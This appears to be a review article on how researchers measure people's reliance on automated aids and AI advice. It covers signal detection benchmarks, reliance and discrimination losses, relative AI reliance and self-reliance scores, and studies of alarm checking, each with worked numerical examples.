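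Comparing separate groups with and without advice can also reveal effects that a compulsory first answer would prevent. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when no money was at stake, participants declined to judge 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. A judge-advisor experiment that required an initial estimate would have removed the option to decline.

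Another method is to vary the advice. If half the operators see an estimate of 40 for an aircraft and the other half see 60, and their average answers differ by 8 points, the aid's weight is 8/20, or 0.4. No one has to answer twice, and the method works even if the aid's estimate is the first thing people see. However, at least one group sees an estimate that the aid did not produce, which is harder to justify in a hospital than in a laboratory.

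Both methods need more participants than the judge-advisor design, because judgments differ more between people than between one person's answers a minute apart. They also measure influence only on average. If half the operators moved ten points toward the aid and the other half moved ten points away, the group's average would not change. When an operator with the aid gives the right answer, researchers cannot tell whether that operator would have given it without the aid.

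## Comparing people with the best possible use of the aid

An operator who switches to the aid's answer in half of the cases where the two disagree may be relying on it too little or too much. If the aid is right in nine out of ten of those cases, the operator should switch more often, and if it is right in only three out of ten, the operator should switch less often. Some researchers therefore calculate how well an ideal user would do with the same aid and the same unaided ability, and measure how far real people fall short of that. Most of them use signal detection theory, which describes how people or machines make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence.

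### Sensitivity and thresholds

Suppose an operator has to decide whether each radar contact is hostile. In signal detection theory, a hostile contact is a signal and a harmless one is noise. The theory represents the operator's evidence that a contact is hostile as a single number. This number is higher on average for hostile contacts, but it follows a bell curve for each kind of contact, and the two curves overlap. The operator sets a threshold and answers "hostile" whenever the number exceeds it.

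Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate (the share of hostile contacts that the operator calls hostile) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless contacts that the operator calls hostile):

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. An operator with a hit rate of 69 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 31 per cent has a *d*′ of 1. If the operator lowered the threshold by half a standard deviation, the hit rate would rise to 84 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 50 per cent, but *d*′ would still be 1 because the operator would be no better at telling hostile aircraft from harmless ones.

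The best threshold depends on how common signals are and how serious each kind of error is. If signals and noise are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, the best threshold lies halfway between the two averages. With that threshold, a *d*′ of 1 gives 69 per cent correct answers, 1.35 gives 75 per cent, 2 gives 84 per cent and 2.95 gives 93 per cent.

### The ideal combination

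If an aid reports how strong its evidence is, and its errors are unrelated to the person's, an ideal user can reach a sensitivity of

*d*′ of the team = √(*d*′ of the person² + *d*′ of the aid²)

To achieve this, the user weights each source's evidence by that source's *d*′ and adds the results. The distance between the two averages is then the sum of the squared sensitivities, and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing one by the other gives the formula. (The best weights for numerical judgments follow the same logic.)

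Many aids give only a yes-or-no cue, which conveys less. An aid that announces "hostile" gives the same message whether its evidence barely passed its threshold or passed it by a wide margin. The ideal user of such an aid keeps two thresholds, a low one for contacts that the aid calls hostile and a high one for those it calls harmless. When signals and noise are equally common, each threshold should be this far from the halfway point:

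ideal shift = ln(chance that the aid is right / chance that it is wrong) / *d*′ of the person

The table shows what an ideal user with an unaided *d*′ of 1 could achieve.

| | 75% reliable aid | 93% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| *d*′ of the aid alone | 1.35 | 2.95 |
| Ideal *d*′ with graded evidence | 1.68 (80% correct) | 3.12 (94% correct) |
| Ideal *d*′ with a yes-or-no cue | 1.53 (78% correct) | 2.96 (93% correct) |
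| Ideal shift of the threshold | 1.10 | 2.59 |

The ideal user of the better aid's yes-or-no cue overrides it in only about one case in 500 and gains almost nothing by looking at the contacts. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that combining a person's judgment with an aid helps most when the two have similar sensitivities. If each has a *d*′ of 1, the best possible combined *d*′ is about 1.3 with a yes-or-no cue and 1.41 with graded evidence.

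### Experiments with a 93 per cent reliable aid

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with this ideal and with several less efficient ways of using an aid. Participants saw images of random blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. In a mostly blue image, each dot had a 52 per cent chance of being blue. A cover story described the images as samples of a fictional mineral, and the aid as a chemical test that was right 93 per cent of the time.

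Each participant practised with and without the aid, then judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, learning after every image whether they had been right. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a colour and a rating of the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. In the third, participants also earned points for correct answers and lost points for errors.

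Average hit and false-alarm rates in the first experiment imply that the aid raised accuracy from about 84 to 90 per cent. But participants could have reached 93 per cent by always copying the aid, and someone who was right 84 per cent of the time alone could have reached about 96 per cent by perfectly combining their own judgments with the aid's.

Bartlett and McCarley calculated the *d*′ each participant would have reached under each of seven models of how a person might use the aid. The last column gives the average predicted *d*′ minus the *d*′ they actually reached, over all three experiments.

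| Model | How the person decides | Prediction minus actual *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Weights both sources' evidence by their sensitivity | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Gives both sources' evidence equal weight | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shifts the threshold by the ideal amount after the aid's verdict | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no signal" only if both do | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever is more sensitive | 0.29 |
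| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

People did better than if they had flipped a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid, but worse than five of the other models predict. Probability matching came closest to their actual performance, although they did not seem to be using that strategy, because their answers leaned toward the aid's much less than it predicts. Their thresholds moved in the right direction after each of the aid's verdicts, but only about half as far as they should have. Researchers call this shortfall "sluggish beta", after beta, a measure of where the threshold lies.

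An alternative explanation is that people deferred to the aid on some images and ignored it on others. Someone who shifts a threshold will override the aid when their own evidence is strong, while someone who defers at random will override it just as often when their evidence is weak. Both models fitted the data about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the sluggish threshold because the deference model fitted best when people's rates of deference were spread evenly from never to always, which they thought unlikely. That spread seems less strange given Himmelstein and Budescu's finding that people often adopt numerical advice outright or decline it completely.

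Later evidence suggests that people do both. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023), people made signal-or-noise judgments from numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people choose at random on each trial between shifting their threshold and using the deference strategy.

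The aid's ratings made no detectable difference. Average *d*′ rose by 0.48 with the ratings in the first experiment and by 0.55 without them in the second, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Presenting the ratings in a different format may not have helped. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, expressed the strength of evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or a verbal description, and people used the aid about equally inefficiently with all four.

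### Why the shortfall can grow as reliance rises

Bartlett, McCarley and two colleagues then varied both the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task. In *Leaving money on the table*, they compared participants with an ideal user. The supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, explains that this user shifts the threshold by the right amount after a yes-or-no cue. Participants fell further short of the ideal with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task. The paper attributes this to people not increasing their dependence on the aid enough when it improved or the task became harder.

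For example, suppose an operator with a *d*′ of 1 works with three aids that give yes-or-no cues. The operator shifts the threshold further for better aids, but not far enough.

| | 60% reliable aid | 75% reliable aid | 93% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's shift | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Ideal shift | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.59 |
| Operator's agreement with the aid | 67% | 81% | 92% |
| Ideal user's agreement with the aid | 68% | 89% | 99.8% |
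| Operator's accuracy | 70.5% | 76.9% | 88.9% |
| Ideal user's accuracy | 70.5% | 77.7% | 93.0% |

As the aid improves, the operator relies on it more, agrees with it more often and becomes more accurate. But the ideal shift grows faster than the operator's, so the shortfall in accuracy grows from zero to 4.1 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at agreement might miss this shortfall and conclude that the operator's reliance was well calibrated.

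Difficulty has a similar effect because the ideal shift is larger when people are less sensitive. On an easier task, where the same operator had a *d*′ of 2, the ideal shift for the 93 per cent aid would be 1.29. A shift of 1.00 would then give an accuracy of 94.4 per cent, 0.3 percentage points below the ideal.

Coming close to the ideal with a poor aid is not evidence of skill. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018), people used aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time, and came closer to the ideal as the aids got worse. Bartlett points out that this happened only because the ideal strategy gets closer to ignoring the aid as its reliability falls. Someone who ignored all three aids in the table would be only 1.4 points below the ideal with the worst one and 23.9 points below it with the best. A shortfall that grows as aids improve therefore shows that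 people are missing more of an aid's benefit, but not that they respond less to better aids.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a different standard and found an apparently opposite effect of difficulty. Students judged whether shapes were more like circles or ellipses, with suggestions from an aid that was right 82 or 50 per cent of the time. The researchers defined efficiency by comparing response times with and without the aid. When each aid had its own session, aided decisions were more efficient for difficult shapes than for easy ones. The researchers did not detect this difference when the aids appeared in random order.

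The two results are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues compared people with their own unaided performance instead of with an ideal user. In the worked example, the 93 per cent aid raises accuracy by 20 points on the harder task and 10 on the easier one, but the operator falls further short of the best possible use of the aid on the harder task. Zhang and colleagues excluded four people who were wrong more than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong. They took this as a sign of inattention, but people who followed the aid closely would make the same errors.

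### Relying the wrong amount and relying in the wrong cases

A shortfall from the ideal doesn't show whether someone follows the aid too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to separate these faults and measure how much each one reduces performance. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI, which is the same as the switch fraction.

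Suppose an operator and an aid each judge 100 contacts. They agree on 60 and are right about 54 of those. They disagree on 20 contacts over open ocean, where the aid is right 16 times, and on 20 near a busy coast, where it is right 6 times. The operator's final score depends on how they settle the 40 disagreements:

| How the operator settles the disagreements | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 72 |
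| Always follows the aid | 76 |
| Follows the aid over the ocean only | 84 |
| Follows the aid in all 20 ocean cases and 10 coastal ones | 80 |
| Follows the aid in 15 ocean cases and 15 coastal ones, at random | 75 |
| Follows the aid in 10 ocean cases and 10 coastal ones, at random | 74 |

Guo and colleagues call the better of the two constant strategies the rational baseline, which is 76 here. The rational benchmark, 84, is the best score someone could expect from choosing case by case with the available information. The eight points between them are the most the operator and the aid can gain by working together.

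The operator who follows the aid in 30 disagreements at random scores 75, while an ideal user who had to follow it in 30 would score 80. The four points between 80 and 84 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often. The five points between 75 and 80 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the eight points available, which gives 0.50 and 0.63. The operator who follows the aid in 20 disagreements relies on it the right amount and so has no reliance loss, but scores even lower because the discrimination loss is ten points.

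Counting accepted errors, as researchers usually do, can be misleading here. The operator who scores 75 does worse than the aid would alone, which suggests they should have relied on it more. But on average this operator accepts wrong advice 13.5 times and rejects right advice only 5.5 times, which looks like relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues point to this contradiction in earlier research. Their framework resolves it in this example, since the operator follows the aid too often near the coast and not often enough over the ocean.

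An older calculation in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* shows that people with some ability to tell right advice from wrong may still do worse than if they always followed the aid. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time alone and the aid is right 70 per cent of the time. Considering the advice takes time, so the person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right after rejecting it. If they accept 70 per cent of the right advice and 30 per cent of the wrong advice, they are right 66 per cent of the time, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the aid.

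Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. Warning people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little. They might have benefited much more from help in recognising its likely mistakes.

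In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from the participants' own opinions. Showing people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting the words it had used in its predictions, and a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell good advice from bad, but it is not obvious how, since one overall figure is the same for every review.

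In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. Some judged each case before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw the prediction immediately. Both groups performed about equally well. In the reanalysis, those who judged first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Judging first may have improved how often people followed the AI without helping them choose when to follow it.

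These estimates depend on what an ideal user could have known. When nearly every case is unique, researchers cannot tell from the data how often the AI is right in cases of that kind. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues treat the ideal user as able to foresee the recorded outcomes, which sets the benchmark too high. In the example, such a user would settle all 40 disagreements correctly and score 94 instead of 84. Guo and colleagues also calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and it supported their conclusions. Their framework covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, not numerical estimates that people can average.

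### Is the ideal a fair standard?

Bartlett and McCarley acknowledge that ideal use of a graded aid is demanding. Their participants would have had to know how their own evidence and the aid's varied and how much more sensitive the aid was, then calculate a weighted average for every image. People rarely have such knowledge outside a laboratory, so falling short of the ideal is not necessarily careless or irrational.

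One reply is that people can do well without exact weights. In the dot experiments, giving equal weight to both sources would have been almost as good as the ideal. Equal weighting works well only if the person and the aid have fairly similar sensitivities. For a person with a *d*′ of 1 and an aid with a *d*′ of 2.95, it gives a team *d*′ of 2.79, which is worse than the aid alone, though that person could copy the aid. Bartlett and McCarley also suggest deferring to the aid when its rating is high and overriding it otherwise, which requires no calculation.

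Participants in these experiments knew that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time and received feedback on every image, so ignorance of its reliability is also a weak excuse for falling short of the best possible use. It is a better excuse for people who have to learn an aid's reliability from experience.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people with an automated aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together. People in pairs also have to judge each other's reliability and combine uncertain opinions, so the difficulty of doing this cannot fully explain why people with an aid were less efficient. The comparison would be weaker evidence of this if the two people in each pair were about equally good, because giving their opinions equal weight would then be ideal.

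The assumption of unrelated errors is harder to defend outside the laboratory. Bartlett and McCarley had a computer generate the aid's evidence separately from the images, so the assumption held by design. A real aid often uses the same sensor readings as the person. Suppose a person with a *d*′ of 1 uses the 75 per cent aid, and the random variations in the person's evidence and the aid's correlate at 0.5. The best possible *d*′ is then 1.40 instead of 1.68. A researcher who assumed independence would wrongly conclude that a person who reached 1.40 had missed much of the aid's benefit.

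Researchers can estimate this correlation from unaided judgments, or they can use a less demanding standard: the performance of the person alone or the aid alone, whichever is better. This standard does not assume independence or require anyone to combine evidence, but participants in the dot experiments still fell short of it.

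## Scoring reliance case by case

An operator can err by rejecting correct advice or accepting incorrect advice. To count these errors separately, researchers compare the operator's first answer, the advice and the operator's final answer with the correct answer in each case.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two scores:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

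relative self-reliance = right answers that the person kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose an operator and an aid classify 100 contacts as hostile or harmless. The operator answers, sees the aid's answer and then answers again.

| Before the advice | Cases | Finally right | Finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |
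| Only the aid right | 30 | 18 (switched) | 12 (kept own answer) |
| Only the operator right | 10 | 5 (kept own answer) | 5 (switched) |

Relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 0.60, and relative self-reliance is 5/10, or 0.50. The operator's accuracy rises from 65 to 78 per cent, but the aid alone is right 85 per cent of the time. The operator's final answers agree with the aid's in 83 per cent of cases, but the two already agreed in 60 per cent before the operator saw any advice. The operator switched in 23 of the 40 disagreements, a switch fraction of 57.5 per cent.

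The operator could have made those 23 switches in other cases. If all 23 had been to right advice, accuracy would have been 88 per cent, higher than the aid's. If the operator had accepted all ten pieces of wrong advice and only 13 of right advice, accuracy would have been 68 per cent. Agreement and the switch fraction are the same each time, so we can't use either to tell a very good user of the aid from a very poor one.

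Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 60 cases of initial agreement because nobody can tell whether a person who gives the same answer throughout relied on the AI or on themselves. They also see an ethical difference between AI advice that leads someone to abandon a right answer and advice that repeats a mistake the person had already made. However, leaving these cases out excludes any harm from false reassurance, since an operator whose wrong answer the aid confirms may become more confident and not check it again.

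### Reading the two scores together

Neither score means much alone, because someone who never switches has a perfect relative self-reliance of 1, and someone who always switches has a perfect relative AI reliance of 1. A person who switches at random in 30 per cent of disagreements will score about 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.70 on relative self-reliance. The two scores add up to about 1 for anyone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. A higher total, such as the operator's 1.10, means that the person switched more readily when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

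Schemmer and colleagues introduced the scores in an experiment. They analysed data from 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's answer. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
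|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without explanations, people switched in 30 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong, so they seem to have been reluctant to switch at all. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, people switched in 39 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong.

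The changes in accuracy are better evidence that the explanations helped. The AI was right only half the time, so agreeing with it more often would not alone have made people more accurate. Accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points after advice with explanations and fell by 1.6 points after advice without them, a statistically significant difference. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the benefit was small at best.

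A good pair of scores does not prove that people can judge an aid's advice. With two options, the advice in a disagreement is right exactly when the person is wrong, so someone who senses when their own answer is likely to be wrong will score well without knowing anything about the aid. For example, a person who switches in 60 per cent of disagreements when their first answer was wrong, and in 30 per cent when it was right, will score 0.60 and 0.70 with any aid.

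The scores can also depend on very few cases. In each set of six questions that He and colleagues gave participants, the AI was wrong about two, so relative self-reliance for a set depended on at most two answers. It was undefined for anyone whose initial answers to both were wrong. The questions had four options, so a person and the AI could also give different wrong answers, which neither score covers. He and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy over all cases of initial disagreement.

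### Three views of the same outcome

Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies took what the reviewers call the traditional view, which is based only on whether the advice and the final answer were right. Another ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two took the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023. It is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

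The table shows how each view labels the eight possible outcomes, with the number of cases from the example.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
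| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
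| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 55 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

"Over-reliance" is a mistake in the traditional view, but in the dominance view it can also be the most helpful thing an aid does, correcting a person's error.

The rate of over-reliance varies just as much. In the traditional view, the operator over-relied in 10 of the 15 cases where the aid was wrong, or 67 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the cases where the operator was first right, which gives 5 of 10, or 50 per cent. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list in an appendix divides the same five cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 12.5 per cent. A reader who compared over-reliance rates across studies without checking the denominators could easily find differences where people behaved identically.

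Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that the traditional view cannot separate the effect of the advice from what people would have done without it. In five of the operator's ten cases of over-reliance, the operator had made the error before seeing the advice. Training in aircraft identification might remove these errors and lower the rate of over-reliance, even if the operator used the aid in the same way. However, the traditional view does not require an answer before the advice, so it also suits aids that show their advice immediately.

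The dominance view has its own measures, which are ratios of odds. In Casolin and colleagues' formulas, "detrimental algorithmic aversion" divides the odds of wrongly keeping one's own answer by the odds of rightly switching. For the operator, this is (12/88) / (18/82), or 0.62. "Automation bias" divides the odds of wrongly switching by the odds of rightly keeping one's answer, which is (5/95) / (5/95), or 1. For both measures, a value below 1 is good. But these odds are calculated over all 100 cases, including the 60 in which the operator and the aid agreed from the start. Without those 60, the first ratio would be 0.52, even though the operator handled every disagreement the same way.

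Most researchers report several measures. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 studies reported final accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. They also counted seven attempts to improve reliance that had positive effects, five that had negative effects and six that had no explicit effect. Some of this disagreement may come from the measures, since an intervention can lower over-reliance according to one measure without changing it according to another.

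Twenty of the studies recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis also point out that the scores assume each case has a fixed right answer. The output of generative AI often has none. An essay plan or summary, for example, can be partly right, or good enough for one reader but not another.

### How more agreement can raise accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that accuracy depends on both the amount of reliance and its quality. The amount is the share of the AI's recommendations that a person follows, and the quality is how well the person chooses which ones to follow. In a two-option task, someone who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones has an expected accuracy of

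expected accuracy = *F* · *P* + (1 − *F*) · (1 − *P*)

where *F* is the share of recommendations the person follows and *P* is the AI's accuracy. The first product represents right advice that the person follows, and the second represents wrong advice that the person rejects. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, following half of its recommendations at random gives an accuracy of 50 per cent, and following 90 per cent of them gives 66 per cent. As long as the AI is better than chance, people can become more accurate just by following it more often.

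Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two hypothetical explanations that both raise accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent. For 100 decisions with an AI that is right 70 times, their example works out as follows:

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Rejects wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
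| Explanation A | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Explanation B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 |

People catch all of the AI's errors when given explanation A and none when given explanation B, but a researcher who measured only accuracy would call the two explanations equally effective.

The example of 100 contacts shows a similar pattern. The operator's first answers matched 65 per cent of the aid's right answers and 33 per cent of its wrong ones, while the final answers matched 86 and 67 per cent. The gap shrank from 31 points to 19, so the final answers separated the aid's right answers from its wrong ones less well than the first answers had. Accuracy still rose by 13 points because the operator agreed more often with an aid that was usually right.

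This calculation also shows a weakness in the approach. Schoeffer and colleagues do not use a first answer, so an operator who had never seen the advice would be scored as following 60 per cent of it, and as doing so with some skill. Their measure of quality therefore combines what people know about the task with how they respond to the advice.

In one reanalysed experiment, by Liu, Lai and Tan, the AI was right about 67 per cent of the time. Participants shown one type of explanation followed 86 per cent of its recommendations and were right 61.5 per cent of the time. The formula gives 62.5 per cent for people who follow the same share at random, so the participants added nothing by choosing when to override the AI.

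A more recent experiment found the same pattern when people saw more of an AI's reasoning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, with an explanation of each verdict.

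| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |

The fuller display made people more accurate, but they overrode fewer of the AI's errors. The drop in overriding was not statistically clear across the experiment's four displays, but there was no sign of an improvement. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded the same way, the gain in accuracy would have been 0.6 percentage points instead of 5.1. Even with the fuller display, people did worse than if they had always followed the AI.

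Mishra and colleagues found that showing people separate AI verdicts from the photographs and the specifications made them follow the AI more when the two verdicts matched. People treated a match as a sign that the AI was right, but the researchers had selected the cars so that it was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts matched.

People can do better than the AI through luck rather than good judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right about seven of ten decisions, someone who follows seven of its recommendations, chosen at random, has an 18 per cent chance of beating it. With 100 decisions and an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time, someone who follows 95 recommendations chosen at random has a 31 per cent chance. Researchers running a small experiment could therefore mistake luck for skill at catching the AI's errors.

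### When nobody could have known that the advice was wrong

Scoring reliance case by case uses information that people did not have when they decided. Suppose an aid is right about 90 of 100 contacts and an operator is right about 70, with unrelated errors. Both are right about 63, only the aid is right about 27, only the operator is right about 7, and both are wrong about 3. An operator who cannot tell which advice is wrong does best to follow all of it, but then has a relative self-reliance of 0, the worst possible score. Rejecting the aid's advice in a random half of the disagreements would raise the score to 0.50 but reduce right answers from 90 to 80.

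Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that "appropriate reliance" has come to mean two things. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, while strategy-graded reliance depends on whether following it was a sensible policy given what the person could expect. The operator who always follows the aid does badly by the first standard and perfectly by the second.

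Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this objection. They distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person could detect, from random errors, which don't. They agree that judging case by case is no help if all the errors are random. They designed their scores for tasks where many errors are systematic, and they expect nobody to reach 1 on both scores.

But they also define reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The operator who always follows the aid fails this test, because the aid also gets 90 answers right by itself. If the aid's errors are undetectable, no policy can be expected to pass the test.

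The best reply to the objection is that many errors are detectable, and that people should not get full marks for a policy of never looking. If the operator could recognise the seven contacts where only the aid is wrong, accuracy would rise to 97 per cent. Whether people can do this depends largely on whether they can check the advice, which Fok and Weld illustrate with a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way through, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly see whether the path crosses a wall. (If it does, the AI's path is wrong, but there may still be another way through.)

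When errors are that easy to see, people seem to reject them. In one experiment in Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, participants who saw the explanations that made the AI's mistakes most obvious had an average over-reliance rate of zero. The researchers caution that a larger sample might not show a rate of exactly zero.

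Fok and Weld also list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in five of these tests allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five, people with the AI did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three, people did as well when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. This fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known.

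They believe that in most tasks people cannot easily verify the AI's answer, whatever explanation comes with it. A judge who has to decide whether a defendant will reoffend cannot check the AI's prediction at the time. If the prediction proves wrong, that alone does not show that the judge was wrong to follow it. It would be fairer to compare the judge's decisions with the best ones someone could have made from the information in the file, as Guo and colleagues' benchmark does.

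## How closely reliance follows experience of an aid

People who start using an aid often don't know how accurate it is. They have to learn this from experience, which is easier if they find out afterwards which advice was correct. Experimenters have used alarms, ship classifiers, face-matching software and language models to study whether people's reliance then settles at a level that suits the aid's accuracy.

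### Following alarms and checking them

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, Schuler (2024) pooled results from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. An imperfect aid helped with one task, for example by raising an alarm when it detected a threat. In some studies, people could check the aid against the raw information, but they had to neglect the other task to do so.

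| Behaviour | Change for each 10-point rise in the accuracy of the alarms or silences | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Following an alarm without checking | +7.4 points | 12 |
| Accepting silence without checking | +8.9 points | 9 |
| Checking an alarm | −5.2 points | 3 |
| Checking a silence | −9.0 points | 2 |

Overall agreement with the aid also rose by 7.9 points for each 10-point increase in the aid's accuracy, but Schuler warns that this could happen even if people based their judgments on the raw information. The figures for following the aid without checking are better evidence of reliance.

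According to these trends, people follow alarms more often than they check them once about 70 per cent of the alarms are right. For silences the figure is about 60 per cent. Schuler compares this with an earlier estimate by Wickens and Dixon that aids less than about 70 per cent accurate do more harm than good, and concludes that people check appropriately. This conclusion is generous, because the figures on checking come from very few publications and the right point to stop checking depends on how much time and effort checking takes.

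Under a rule by Jessie Yang, which Schuler uses, whether people should check an alarm depends heavily on how many points they lose by checking. Suppose a right answer earns 5 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and checking always reveals the truth. If checking deducts 1 point, people should check alarms that are right between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. If it deducts 3 points, they should never check, and should follow every alarm if more than half are right and otherwise ignore them all.

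Schuler tested how people adapt by having 125 students act as drone operators. In each of 100 ten-second trials, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an aid indicated whether four images contained a threat. They could switch to the images to check, but then could not see the tracking task. After every trial, they learned whether their answer was right. Each student worked with one of five aids.

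| Alarms that were right | Followed without checking, first and last quarter | Ignored without checking, first and last quarter | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | Ignore |
| 33% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | Ignore |
| 46% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | Ignore |
| 57% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | Follow |
| 67% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | Follow |

Four of the five groups moved toward the best response, but none came close to it, and all five still checked at least 40 per cent of alarms in the last quarter. The group whose alarms were right 46 per cent of the time moved away from the best response, but this lost them few points, since following an alarm earned only 0.4 points less on average than ignoring it.

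The "best response" is uncertain. Schuler compared tracking scores in trials with and without checking, and estimated that checking lowered scores by 3.97 points. If the better trackers also checked less, this estimate is too high. If the true loss was below 2.5 points, checking alarms that were right about half the time would have been the best policy, and the students would look more sensible.

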